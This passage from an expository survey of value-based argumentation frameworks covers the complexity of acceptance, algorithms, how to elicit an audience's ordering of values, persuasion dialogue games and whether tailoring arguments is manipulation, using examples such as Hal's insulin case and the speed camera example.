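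The parity rule no longer works when an argument has several attackers, because an ordering that defeats one attacker may also defeat an argument needed against another. In the worst case we may have to consider as many lines as there are orderings.

### Finding an ordering by following a path

Kim and colleagues have a method for frameworks in which at most two arguments share a value. We can use it to look for an audience that accepts a in the city example. Argument b attacks a and has the same value, so the attack succeeds under every ordering of the values, and something must defeat b. Only d attacks b, so economics must rank above sustainability. But c attacks d and has the same value, so something must also defeat c. Only f attacks c, so traffic must rank above economics. The other traffic argument, e, attacks nothing, so we can stop.

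The sequence (a, b, d, c, f) is a "certifying path". It gives the ordering T > E > S, the only one in the table under which a is accepted. Kim and colleagues prove that, in frameworks of this kind, some audience accepts an argument exactly when it has a certifying path. They describe the search as a game in which a proponent defends a and an opponent replies with the other argument of the same value whenever that argument is a threat. The opponent has at most one possible reply, but the proponent may have several and cannot choose an argument that attacks one already chosen. This restriction makes the search difficult in general.

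### Where the problem becomes easy

Dunne's *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* shows that subjective acceptance stays NP-complete even when the graph is a binary tree and at most three arguments share each value. Dung's framework, by contrast, is easy to solve on any graph without cycles, using a version of the single-audience procedure. Trees don't make subjective acceptance easy because arguments with the same value have the same rank in an audience's ordering, even if they are on different branches.

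Dunne conjectured that subjective acceptance would be easy to decide if each value had at most two arguments, or if few attacks were between arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues refuted both conjectures with a single construction, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Their frameworks have at most two arguments per value and only one attack between arguments with the same value, yet subjective acceptance remains NP-complete and objective acceptance remains coNP-complete.

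The limit of two arguments per value does help if the graph is also bipartite, meaning that the arguments divide into two sets with no attacks within either. The arguments the proponent needs for a certifying path are then all in the same set, so they cannot attack each other, and a program can find the path in polynomial time. Since every tree is bipartite, the problem is easy on trees with two arguments per value, but it is hard with three.

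Another approach uses the graph of the values, which has an arrow from one value to another whenever an argument with the first value attacks an argument with the second. Suppose this graph is a chain. An attack from far along the chain matters only if all the links in between hold, so we only need to know where the first broken link is. Dunne uses this to group orderings that must give the same result. With ten values in a chain, a program needs to check at most 30 groups. (His theorem as printed gives 20, but its proof gives 30.) If the ten values form a tree, the limit is 512. Both limits are far below the 3,628,800 complete orderings, but this reduction disappears once the graph is even slightly more complicated than a tree.

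Kim and colleagues get a more general result by adding the hidden connections to the graph. Their "extended graph" links two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and the extended graph of the city example has treewidth 2. For any fixed limit on the treewidth of the extended graph, a program can decide both kinds of acceptance in time proportional to the size of the framework.

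| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| each argument has its own value | trivial |
| binary tree, at most three arguments per value | hard |
| at most two arguments per value | hard |
| at most two arguments per value, bipartite graph | polynomial time |
| graph of the values is bipartite | hard |
| graph of the values has treewidth 2 | hard |
| extended graph has bounded treewidth | linear time |

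The linear-time result has limited practical use. It follows from a general theorem of logic, and Kim and colleagues say the resulting algorithm leaves much room for improvement. The extended graph also links every two arguments that promote the same value, so a value with 20 arguments gives the graph a treewidth of at least 19. The method therefore suits frameworks with many values and few arguments for each. The frameworks that Bench-Capon expects to be most useful have few enough values that a program can try every ordering.

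### Practical algorithms

Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, describe an algorithm that usually avoids most of the computation. It builds a tree of an argument's attackers, their attackers and so on, ending each branch when a value reappears after a different one. It then tests the argument with a particular value ranked first, which often settles the argument's status however the other values are ordered. If it doesn't, the algorithm orders the remaining values, stopping as soon as it finds one ordering under which the argument is accepted and another under which it is rejected.

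They compared the algorithm with a naive method on 9,844 random frameworks, which had two to nine values and up to 20 arguments. The table gives the average times for three of the eight groups:

| Values | New algorithm | Naive method | Orderings tried by the naive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 ms | 0.03 ms | 2 |
| 5 | 0.91 ms | 7.17 ms | 120 |
| 9 | 103.40 ms | 45,676.53 ms | 362,880 |

With nine values, the new algorithm was over 400 times faster than the naive method and examined an average of only 5.92 orderings. But many of these were partial orderings, such as "this value first", so the running times are a fairer comparison than the counts. The naive method was also a weak baseline, because it tried every ordering even after two had given different answers. In another test, with 30 arguments and 15 values, the new algorithm examined an average of 83.22 orderings. Nofal and colleagues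 think its running time may still grow exponentially. They tested it on random frameworks, and real debates may be easier or harder.

A program can also use a satisfiability solver, a highly optimised tool for problems like 3-SAT. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* translates a framework into a logical formula. The formula has one variable for whether each argument is accepted, and one for each ordered pair of values, for whether the audience prefers the first to the second. Some clauses force the preferences to form a complete ordering, and others force the accepted arguments to be conflict-free and to defend themselves. With the added clause "x is accepted", the formula is satisfiable exactly when some audience accepts x. To test objective acceptance, Dunne adds a new argument that has the same value as x and is attacked only by x. Every audience accepts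 x exactly when no audience accepts the new argument.

With n arguments, m values and t attacks, the standard form of the formula has n + m² + t variables, so a framework with 100 arguments, ten values and 300 attacks needs 500. The number of clauses grows with the cube of m or the square of n, whichever is larger, and Dunne acknowledges that this could be an obstacle. One printed clause lacks a negation sign and, as it stands, would prevent any accepted argument from defeating another. Any solution the solver finds includes the ordering, so the user can check it. If some of an audience's preferences are already known, the program can add them as further clauses.

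### When the facts are uncertain

The uniqueness theorem does not apply if all the arguments in a cycle have the same value. Bench-Capon thinks such a cycle is a sign of flawed reasoning. He compares an odd cycle to a paradox and regards an even one as a dilemma that people should resolve before they argue about what to do. But sometimes people have to decide before they know the facts. In Hal's case, the argument that Carla has ample insulin (G) and its denial (H) form such a cycle, so each audience has one preferred extension with G and one with H. With n independent disputes of this kind, a single audience could have 2ⁿ preferred extensions.

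We then have to ask two questions about an argument: whether every audience accepts it or only some do, and whether an audience accepts it in all its preferred extensions or only in some. Combining them gives four kinds of acceptance. Here are the results for Hal's case, including F, the argument that he endangers Carla's life:

| Argument | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
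| A: Hal was justified | only with G | with G or H |
| B: infringing property rights is wrong | with G or H | never |
| C: compensation prevents the infringement | never | with G or H |
| D: nobody should die of poverty | with G or H | with G or H |
| F: Hal endangers Carla's life | only with H | never |

The four kinds are as follows:

- **Every audience, in every extension.** Only D meets this standard, which is Bench-Capon's definition of objective acceptance.
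- **Every audience, in at least one extension.** A qualifies, and so do G and H themselves. No ordering of the values rules these arguments out, but the facts might.
- **At least one audience, in every extension.** A, B and C qualify. Some audience can accept each of them without knowing how much insulin Carla has.
- **At least one audience, in at least one extension.** This is Bench-Capon's definition of subjective acceptance, and it is the only standard that F meets. F needs both an audience that ranks life first and a shortage of insulin.

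Any argument that meets the strictest standard also meets the other three. Neither of the middle two implies the other, since G meets only the one that requires every audience and B meets only the one that requires every extension. An agent can use these standards to decide whether to investigate the facts or discuss the values. Looking in Carla's cupboard could settle the dispute over A but not the disputes over B and C, because the audiences disagree about B and C whatever is in the cupboard.

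## Finding out how an audience orders its values

Bench-Capon's procedure needs the audience's ordering of values as input. An agent acting for a person therefore has to find out how that person ranks the values, as does anyone who wants to persuade them. The agent can ask directly, work out the ordering in a dialogue about the arguments, infer it from past decisions, or estimate it from people's choices and the reasons they give.

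### Asking for comparisons

The simplest method is to ask the audience which of two values matters more, and repeat with other pairs. Five values have 120 orderings, and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64, so in the worst case an agent needs at least seven questions. Seven are enough if the agent first compares two pairs and then the two winners. Those three questions put three values in order, and the agent can place each of the other two with two more questions.

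Asking about all ten pairs takes longer but can reveal inconsistent preferences. Someone might prefer life to privacy, privacy to property, and property to life. The seven-question method skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so it would not reveal this cycle.

An agent often needs only part of the ordering. The speed camera example has four values, and a complete ordering would take up to five questions. But the agent can determine the outcome with three, by asking whether life or compliance matters more and then comparing the winner with freedom and with the budget.

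A more serious problem is that people's answers may not mean what the framework assumes. If asked whether life or property matters more, most people would say life. Many of them would probably also say that Hal should pay for the insulin, but in Bench-Capon's framework only an audience that ranks property above life can accept that.

### Building the ordering in a dialogue

In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005) ask people about arguments rather than about how they order their values. They follow Searle, who held that preferences are typically the product of reasoning about what to do, so people can't be expected to supply them beforehand. But people usually lean towards accepting some arguments and rejecting others. A politician drafting a manifesto may insist on the arguments for her main aims, refuse any argument for raising taxes, and accept others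 only if they help.

In one method, a person marks each argument as desired, optional or rejected. A "position" is a set that contains all the desired arguments and none of the rejected ones. It may include optional arguments, but only to defend desired ones, and the set must be admissible for at least one audience.

A proponent and an opponent then try to build a position. The proponent puts forward all the desired arguments. If one of them attacks another, the opponent points this out, and the proponent has to declare that the attacked argument's value ranks higher. Once the desired arguments are compatible, the opponent looks for outside arguments that defeat a member of the set and that no member defeats in return. The proponent has four possible replies:

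1. Add an optional argument that is compatible with the set and certain to defeat the attacker, because the two share a value or an earlier declaration ranks its value higher.
2. Declare that the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's.
3. Add a compatible optional argument, and declare the preference that lets it defeat the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with the set, and declare the preferences needed to resolve the conflict and defeat the attacker.

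The proponent tries the replies in this order to keep its options open. Every added argument may need defending, and every declared preference restricts later replies because the preferences must be consistent with each other. If the opponent runs out of moves, the proponent's arguments form a position, and the declared preferences describe an audience that can hold it. If the proponent gets stuck, an earlier choice may have been wrong, and the program may have to go back and try another.

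Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that whenever the proponent wins, the result is a position for the audience described. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if the desired arguments belong to any position, the proponent can win some dialogue about them. In their worked example, which has 16 arguments and five values, the proponent answers six challenges and adds three optional arguments. The declared preferences leave three of the 120 possible orderings of the values.

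Hal's case shows what we can learn from how a person marks the arguments. As before, B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A and D promote life, and B and C promote property. In each row of the table, the arguments not marked as desired are optional.

| Desired | Opponent's challenge | Proponent's reply | Preference declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D attacks C | reply 2 | property above life |
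| B | C attacks B | reply 3, adding D | life above property |
| D | none | none needed | none |
| A | B attacks A | reply 1, adding C, then reply 2 when D attacks C | property above life |
| A | B attacks A | reply 2 | life above property |
| B and C | C attacks B | none possible | no ordering fits |

Accepting C shows that the person ranks property above life, and accepting B shows the opposite. Accepting A shows neither, because the proponent can defend it under either ordering. But a program that tried the replies in the recommended order would add C, meet the challenge from D, and finish with property above life. Recording this as the person's preference would be a mistake, because the dialogue finds just one audience that can hold the position. The program would still have to check whether an audience with the opposite preference could hold it too.

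The task is easier when we know every argument a person accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose running time is proportional to the square of the number of arguments. Each attack within the accepted set must fail, which fixes a preference between two values, and each argument outside the set must be defeated by a member. For example, if someone accepts exactly A, C and D, then D's attack on C must fail, so property ranks above life. The person rejects B because C defeats it.

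(The printed algorithm can miss a preference. Suppose a red argument attacks one of two blue ones, and a person accepts the red argument and the other blue one. The person must rank red above blue, but the algorithm reports no preference.)

### Reading the ordering from past decisions

Courts publish reasons with their decisions, so readers can look for the values behind them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace this idea in artificial intelligence to Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, who argued in 1993 that when the arguments on both sides are otherwise balanced, a court should favour the side that better serves the purposes of the law. Berman and Hafner's examples were property disputes over wild animals.

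In *Pierson v Post*, the dispute over the hunted fox, the court found for Pierson, holding that pursuit alone did not give Post possession. This rule keeps the law clear. The dissenting judge thought a reasonable prospect of capture should be enough, because killing foxes is useful and should be encouraged. The two arguments attack each other, so the decision implies that the court ranked clear law above useful activity.

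The argument in *Young v Hitchens*, an English case of 1844, has more steps. Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens went through the gap and caught them. Young had not yet taken possession of the fish, but he was pursuing his livelihood and was likely to succeed. The reply was that Hitchens was a competitor, and the counterargument was that he had competed unfairly. The court said that regulating competition was not its job, and found for Hitchens.

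Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that Young could have won if economic activity had ranked above the limits on the court's role, because the court's reply would then not have defeated the argument about unfair competition. The decision therefore suggests that the court ranked those limits higher. Their reconstruction also implies that economic activity must rank above clear law, because the argument that Hitchens was a competitor, which promotes economic activity, has to defeat the argument that Young's efforts promised success, which they label with the value of clear law.

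Combining the two cases gives a complete ordering of four values: the limits on the court's role, economic activity, clear law and useful activity. But *Pierson* was a New York case from 1805 and *Young* was an English case from almost forty years later, so perhaps no court ever held this ordering.

The same ordering of values can also explain different results. In *Ghen v Rich*, a Massachusetts case of 1881, Ghen harpooned a whale that later washed ashore. The man who found it sold it to Rich, although local custom required him to report it so that Ghen could claim it and pay him a fee. Ghen won even though he had never had physical possession, while Young had lost. The difference was that whaling had an established convention about ownership. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the argument from this convention the same value as the argument that courts should not regulate competition, since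 both are reasons for the court not to make new law. The argument from convention therefore defeats the argument about competition under any ordering. It also defeats the objection about possession under the ordering we have just inferred.

Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed this kind of inference into a method called theory construction. A theory explains earlier decisions by the value preferences they seem to reflect and applies those preferences to new cases. The preference inferred from *Pierson*, for instance, would also count against someone who was hunting a different pest and had not yet caught it. Two later systems, CATE and AGATHA, built on this work.

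The inferred preferences depend on how one reads the precedents, and scholars disagree about *Keeble*, the duck pond case. The preferences can also go out of date. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that attitudes to regulating competition swing back and forth, so a later court might overturn *Young*.

### Estimating the ordering from choices and reasons

Most people don't publish reasons for their choices as judges do, but they can explain them. A choice alone may not reveal much, since someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, therefore combine choices with written reasons. They assume that any values that influenced a choice will appear in the reasons people give for it.

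Liscio and colleagues used data from a consultation on energy policy that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving energy to the market. 876 of them gave at least one reason, for a total of 3,229. Four annotators found 18 values in the reasons, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent.

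They linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mentioned the value. To rank a participant's values from choices alone, they added up the points the participant gave to the options linked to each value. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six options, so it scores 100 however the participant divides the points, and no other value can rank above it.

The reasons can correct this. If a participant mentions one value in support of an option but the current ranking puts an unmentioned value higher, one of the methods removes the link between the unmentioned value and that option. In the paper's example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Suppose this participant gives only one reason, for the 30 points that went to the market option, and mentions only leadership. The scores change as follows:

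| Value | Linked options | Score from choices | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 | 30 |

Leadership moves above cooperation, as intended. But nature and landscape, which the participant never mentioned, now ties with cost-effectiveness at the top. It was not linked to the market option, so it could not lose any points.

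Siebert, Liscio and colleagues had introduced this method and four others in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022). One uses only the choices, and another only counts how often each value appears in the reasons. A third uses the reasons to break ties. The fourth looks for conflicts between a participant's reasons for different options, and removes links in much the same way. Liscio and colleagues compared the rankings with the judgements of human evaluators and found that resolving conflicts between choices and reasons improved the estimates. This is evidence that the methods come closer to how other people interpret a participant, which may differ from how the participant would rank the values.

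The 2024 paper also tests a method for deciding whom to question first. The method ranks each participant's values once from their choices and once from their reasons, then selects the people whose two rankings differ most. Each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders adds two to the difference, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds one. The agent then asks these people whether it has understood their reasons. The experiment used annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers. The method did about as well as standard ways of choosing which texts to label.

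### Whether any ordering fits

All these methods work backwards from what people accept or choose to the preferences that might explain it. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*. Given a graph of arguments, each labelled accepted, rejected or undecided, they ask whether any preference ordering would produce those labels. An accepted argument must have only rejected defeaters (or none), a rejected one must have an accepted defeater, and an argument that meets neither condition must be undecided.

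The answer depends on how preferences affect attacks, but for all four treatments a program can find it in polynomial time:

| Treatment | When some ordering produces the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Retention | The verdicts are already possible without preferences. |
| Reversal | Accepted arguments have attacks only to or from rejected ones, every rejected argument has an attack to or from an accepted one, and every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle. |
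| Doubling | As for reversal, except that each undecided argument only needs an attack to or from an undecided one. |
| Removal | There is no equally simple test, but an algorithm finds an ordering or shows that none exists. |

For removal, the algorithm first checks that each rejected argument has an accepted attacker. It then assigns every argument the number 0. Higher numbers mean less preferred, and the algorithm raises them until every attack that has to fail comes from an argument less preferred than the one it attacks. If any number exceeds the total number of arguments, no ordering fits. The running time grows with the cube of the number of arguments.

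Zaninotto and colleagues also prove that if removal and reversal can both explain a set of verdicts, no preferences were needed to explain them. The same holds for removal and doubling. In Hal's case, someone who accepts A, C and D and rejects B must be using removal, because D attacks C and the other treatments never let a person accept both. Someone who accepts A and C but rejects B and D cannot be using removal, because nothing attacks D. An agent that assumes the wrong treatment may therefore judge a person's verdicts inconsistent when another treatment explains them.

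These results concern preferences between individual arguments, and an ordering of values is more restrictive. Suppose someone accepts all four of the arguments about Hal. Under removal, an ordering of the arguments can account for this, since preferring A to B, B to C and C to D makes every attack fail. But B and C both promote property, so no ordering of the values can make C's attack on B fail.

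### When the answers do not settle the ordering

If no ordering fits, the person may have been inconsistent, or the model may be wrong. Someone who accepts both B and C may think that infringing property rights is generally wrong but that compensation makes Hal's case an exception. That view is reasonable, and the error would be in the graph, which treats the exception as an attack on the general principle. Liscio and colleagues suggest going back to the participant, who can correct a misread reason or reconsider a real inconsistency.

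More often, several orderings fit. In the city development example, a person who accepts exactly b, c, e and f must rank economics above traffic, but sustainability could come first, second or last. The agent can keep all three orderings while they give the same result, and ask another question when a new argument makes their results differ.

People may also misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Suppose a motorist ranks life first, then freedom, the budget and compliance. In the speed camera example, cameras and education tie under this ordering. If she dislikes cameras, she can claim to rank freedom above life, and education wins. Her answers are consistent, so checking whether an ordering fits them will not expose her. The agent could ask about another policy that saves lives but reduces privacy, since she would have to reject that one too or contradict herself. Past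 decisions are harder to fake, at least if the person made them before knowing how the agent would use them.

If the ordering forms during the conversation, as Searle thought it usually does, the program can influence it by accident. Someone who is sure only that Hal was justified might rank property above life because the program suggested compensation first, or life above property because it suggested that preference first. Before recording either answer, the program should explain that Hal has to pay Carla if property ranks above life, but not if life ranks above property.

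## Persuading someone who orders values differently

An agent can persuade a listener more easily if it knows how the listener orders values, because that ordering decides whether an argument works. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out, the argument that convinced the speaker may be useless to a listener with a different ordering. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* gives the example of academics who want more public money to maintain university standards. A government that refuses to raise taxes can agree that standards matter and still turn them down. The academics might do better to argue that good universities strengthen the economy, if that is what the government cares about most.

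### Two more arguments about Hal

Suppose a speaker wants to convince someone who ranks life first that Hal should pay for the insulin. E, the argument that poverty is no defence to theft, promotes property, so it cannot defeat D, the argument that nobody should die of poverty. A, the argument that Hal was justified, also attacks E and, for this listener, defeats it.

Argument F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life, attacks A. Argument C, the argument for compensation, attacks F. The table shows the preferred extensions as the graph grows. The last row leaves out F and adds a new argument, K, explained below.

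| Arguments in the graph | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| A to E | {A, B, D} | {A, C, E} |
| A to F | {B, D, E, F} | {A, C, E} |
| A to E, and K | {A, C, K} | {A, C, E, K} |

F defeats A, so the life-first listener no longer thinks Hal was justified. The listener also now accepts E, since A was its only attacker. But E still cannot defeat D, and D still defeats C, so the listener continues to reject compensation, which was the question at issue.

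(In his 2003 paper, Bench-Capon adds the factual dispute over Carla's supply and gives {H, F, D, B} as the life-first extension if she is short of insulin. E belongs in that set too, because F has defeated its only attacker. *Agreeing to Differ*, which leaves out the factual dispute, correctly lists E.)

The speaker needs an argument that attacks D and promotes life, the value this listener ranks first. One such argument, K, is that if people may take insulin without paying, fewer diabetics will keep a spare supply, and someone in Hal's position will die. K defeats D for both audiences, which reinstates C, so the life-first listener now accepts that Hal should pay. K is a factual claim, so a careful listener would ask for evidence.

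### A game in which the listener sets the ordering

*Agreeing to Differ* turns persuasion into a game between a defender, who puts forward a claim, and a challenger, who has to be convinced. They take the graph as given and argue by making these moves:

| Move | Player | Use |
|---|---|---|
| COUNTER | either | attack the argument that the other player has just put forward |
| BACKUP | challenger | return to an earlier argument of the defender's and attack it in a different way |
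| RETRACT | defender | abandon a failed line of defence and start again from the claim |
| VALUE | challenger | declare that an attack fails because its target promotes a more important value |

The first three moves come from an earlier game without values. A player cannot use an argument that is attacked by one already in play. If an early reply attacks an argument that the defender needs later, the defender has to retract that reply and start again with a different one.

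Only the challenger can play VALUE, because the defender is trying to persuade the challenger and cannot set the challenger's priorities. Declarations are binding, so neither player can afterwards use an attack that fails under the declared preferences or any that follow from them. The players also cannot return to a value once the line of argument has moved to another, because an argument that did so could not affect the claim.

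With all six arguments in the graph, the game can go as follows:

1. The defender claims A, that Hal was justified.
2. The challenger counters with F, that he is endangering Carla.
3. The defender counters with C, that compensation would keep her safe.
4. The challenger cannot use D against C, because D would return to the value of life. The challenger instead plays VALUE, ranking life above property. C's attack on F now fails, and the dispute returns to F.
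5. The defender has no other answer to F and loses.

A challenger who ranks property above life has no reply at step 4 and must accept A. If the challenger had opened with B, that infringing property rights is wrong, ranking life above property would have disabled B's own attack on A. The right move would then have been to back up and attack A with F. (As printed, the condition for playing VALUE requires both arguments to be the defender's. The example works only if the condition also covers the challenger's arguments, such as F.)

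The defender can lose and still believe A, because what the defender accepts depends on the defender's own ordering of values. Winning is difficult because the challenger can choose an ordering during the game to suit the dispute. Bench-Capon concludes that persuasion is possible in this game only if the claim is objectively acceptable. Persuading someone with a settled ordering is easier, since the claim only has to be acceptable under that ordering.

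Bench-Capon also sketches a version in which each player defends several arguments. Suppose one player says Hal had an absolute right to the insulin, and the other says he had a right to it only if he pays. To protect C from D, the second player has to rank property above life. C then defeats both B and F, so this player must accept A. The first player cannot save A from F without accepting C, so each has persuaded the other of something. But this works only on people who would rather change their ordering than give up their argument, since someone who firmly ranks life first can drop A.

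### Putting a proposal forward piece by piece

Bench-Capon's players start with a complete graph. In practice, people often learn each other's arguments as they talk. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, present a protocol called PARMA, in which a speaker builds a proposal from the parts of the practical reasoning scheme. A minister proposing speed cameras would have to make five statements in order:

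1. the circumstances: too many people die on the roads, and many motorists speed
2. the action: install cameras
3. the consequences: motorists will slow down and fewer people will die
4. the goal that these consequences achieve: an acceptable number of deaths
5. the purpose: achieving this goal promotes life

Each statement adds to the minister's "commitment store", a public record of what the minister must defend if challenged. The other party can ask about any part of the proposal, or deny a part the minister is already committed to. A denial goes into the other party's store. If the minister accepts it, the minister becomes committed to the opposite of the original statement. Rejecting it ends the dialogue with a recorded disagreement. The dialogue also ends if either party leaves or they agree on an action. Atkinson and colleagues wrote a Java program that runs such dialogues between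 two people and blocks illegal moves.

The PARMA protocol works well for identifying what kind of disagreement the parties have, because its fifteen kinds of attack cover the same objections as the first sixteen critical questions. But it has no move for declaring a ranking of values or arguing for one. Atkinson and colleagues say the parties may need another type of dialogue for that.

### Choosing arguments from a model of the listener

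Black and Atkinson, in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, study two agents who want to agree on an action but may want it for different reasons. Each agent builds arguments from its own AATS+V-style model and judges them by its own ordering of values. One agent opens the dialogue by naming a goal, and the two then take turns. An agent can assert an argument that neither agent has yet asserted, agree to an action, or offer to close the dialogue. Two consecutive agreements to the same action end the dialogue successfully, and two consecutive offers to close end it in failure.

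At each turn, an agent follows the first of these instructions that it can:

1. Agree to a proposed action that it finds acceptable.
2. Assert an argument for an action that it finds acceptable.
3. Assert an argument against a proposed action that it finds unacceptable.
4. Offer to close.

If the persuading agent has several arguments to choose from, it uses a model of the other agent's "winning value". This is the value behind the argument for acting that the other agent would accept after hearing all the arguments. It may not be the value the other agent ranks highest, because there may be no good argument from that value. The model gives each value a score from 0 to 1, and the persuading agent picks an argument from the value with the highest score.

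In Black and Atkinson's example, agents Ag1 and Ag2 are deciding what to do together on Saturday. Ag1 ranks company first, then distance (staying nearby), variety and money. Ag2 has exactly the opposite ordering. Ag1's model of Ag2 starts with scores of 1 for company, 0.9 for distance, and 0.8 each for variety and money, so it is badly wrong. The dialogue runs as follows:

| Ag1 argues for | Ag2's reply | Change to Ag1's model |
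|---|---|---|
| a restaurant, for the company | it is too far away | company falls to 0.8 |
| a picnic, because it is nearby | it lacks variety | distance falls to 0.7 |
| a picnic, because it is cheap | agrees | – |

Ag1 still wants the picnic for the company, and Ag2 accepts it because it saves money. Neither has changed its ordering. Ag1 was a little lucky, since company, variety and money all had a score of 0.8 before its third attempt. It could equally well have argued for the picnic on grounds of company, which would have cost another exchange. (Under the published rule for updating the model, the score for distance should have fallen to 0, because Ag1 had no other argument from distance and no objections left to raise. The next choice would have been the same.)

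Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue of this kind ends, and that any agreement is acceptable to both agents given what they know by then. Suppose both agents would accept some action if they pooled all their arguments. Black and Atkinson also prove that the agents are certain to reach an agreement if one of them finds this action acceptable at some point in the dialogue and has correctly identified the other's winning value.

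The agreement may be the wrong one, however. In another of their examples, Ag1 has an argument for action a1 and an objection to action a2, while Ag2 has an argument for a2 and a different objection to it. Each agent gives its own objection so little weight that it is willing to do a2 anyway. The strategy tells agents to raise objections only to actions they reject, so neither mentions its objection, and they agree on a2. But each objection would have been decisive for the other agent, so if they had shared all their arguments, both would have rejected a2 and accepted a1.

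### When to ask, when to stop and when to argue about the ordering

If every audience accepts the claim, the speaker can start arguing without asking about values. Otherwise, the speaker has to weigh the drawbacks of asking a question against those of guessing wrong. *Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon, 2012) defines efficient persuasion as minimising the information the parties can expect to exchange.

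A rough calculation suggests when to ask. Suppose the speaker has n arguments for an action, each from a different value, and exactly one will work, with each equally likely to be the one. Trying them in random order takes n utterances on average, counting the listener's rejections and ending with the successful argument. Asking first takes three: the question, the answer and the right argument. The speaker should ask if there are more than three candidates, and guess if there are fewer than three or if one is clearly the most likely to work. Ag1 needed five utterances to persuade Ag2, so asking would have saved two.

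Once the listener accepts the claim, further arguments can't help the speaker and may start new disputes. In the original dispute over the insulin, a listener who puts life first accepts that Hal was justified even after hearing the objection about property rights. A speaker who then answers that objection with C, the argument for compensation, gains nothing and starts a second dispute, in which D defeats C.

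If no available argument works, the speaker can look for a new one that promotes a value the listener ranks higher, as K does. If there isn't one, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say, the speaker must persuade the listener to accept a different ordering before returning to the original claim. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* supports such dialogues by letting the parties put forward arguments for preferences, which others can then attack.

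Changing someone's ordering is a drastic way to win one point, because the new ordering applies to every other argument too. With A to F in the graph, a listener who switches from life first to property first changes their verdict on every argument except E. Someone who might have agreed that Hal should pay could reasonably refuse to accept the other changes.

### From agents to people

Black and Atkinson's proofs concern agents that apply their value orderings without error. People are less predictable and may not have a complete ordering. Hadoux and Hunter (2019) apply the idea to people in *Comfort or safety?* by gathering a participant's concerns and using them to choose arguments. They regard an argument's impact on its audience's concerns as a key part of its quality.

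To test whether tailoring arguments to a listener's concerns makes them more persuasive, a trial must compare them with arguments of similar quality that ignore those concerns. Otherwise, the tailored arguments might succeed only because they are better in general. The trial should also check whether people still hold their new opinion later, since someone may agree with a persistent program just to end the conversation.

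### Whether tailoring is manipulation

Bench-Capon argues that a defender need not be insincere in offering reasoning that they do not personally find persuasive, because they believe the claim independently. This responds to a version of the worry that choosing arguments for their effect on the listener may be manipulative. One could add that an argument from a value the listener gives little weight gives them little reason to agree, so ignoring their values would hardly be more respectful.

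Bench-Capon's reply covers only what the speaker says. Suppose the speaker knows that Carla may need the insulin and wants a life-first listener to accept that Hal was justified. The speaker can succeed by keeping quiet about F, without saying anything false. The listener then applies their own ordering correctly but reaches a conclusion they would reject if they knew what the speaker knows.

A program can use the framework to detect persuasion that depends on an omission. It computes the listener's preferred extension twice, once from the arguments the speaker has given and once from all the arguments the speaker knows. If the claim belongs only to the first extension, the persuasion depended on an omission. An agent can fairly stop after one argument if the rest would leave the listener's conclusion unchanged, but it should disclose any argument that would overturn that conclusion.

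This check is necessary even when agents have good intentions. Black and Atkinson assume that their agents never mislead one another, but the agents can still settle on an action that both would have rejected with full information. The check is also necessary with PARMA's public record. The record can expose a speaker who contradicts an earlier commitment, but commitments need not match the speaker's beliefs, and it omits whatever the speaker chose not to mention.

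Another worry is that a speaker can trap people with their own answers. Bench-Capon describes the common tactic of establishing the audience's preferences on an uncontroversial issue and then showing that they imply a more debatable conclusion. It is fair to ask people to be consistent, and the tactic may reveal something they had overlooked. But someone who dislikes the conclusion may have good reason to reconsider the first answer instead. Bench-Capon's game does not allow this, because the challenger cannot withdraw a declared preference. An agent that uses the tactic on people should let them do so.

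## Reaching a joint decision when audiences disagree

A persuader only has to satisfy the listener's value ordering, but a committee or a government has to make one decision for people with different orderings, and no one's ordering takes priority. It can limit itself to acting on what everyone accepts, develop shared criteria through discussion, or use a rule to combine its members' value orderings, argument graphs or verdicts.

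### Acting on what everyone accepts

The safest course is to act on an argument that every member accepts. To find one, the group only needs to check the value orderings its members hold, which is far less work than checking every possible ordering.

Suppose three ministers are deciding between speed cameras and driver education. They all rank compliance last, and they order the other values as follows:

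| Minister | Ordering | Cameras | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | life > freedom > budget | acceptable | acceptable |
| Ben | freedom > budget > life | rejected | rejected |
| Cleo | budget > life > freedom | acceptable | rejected |

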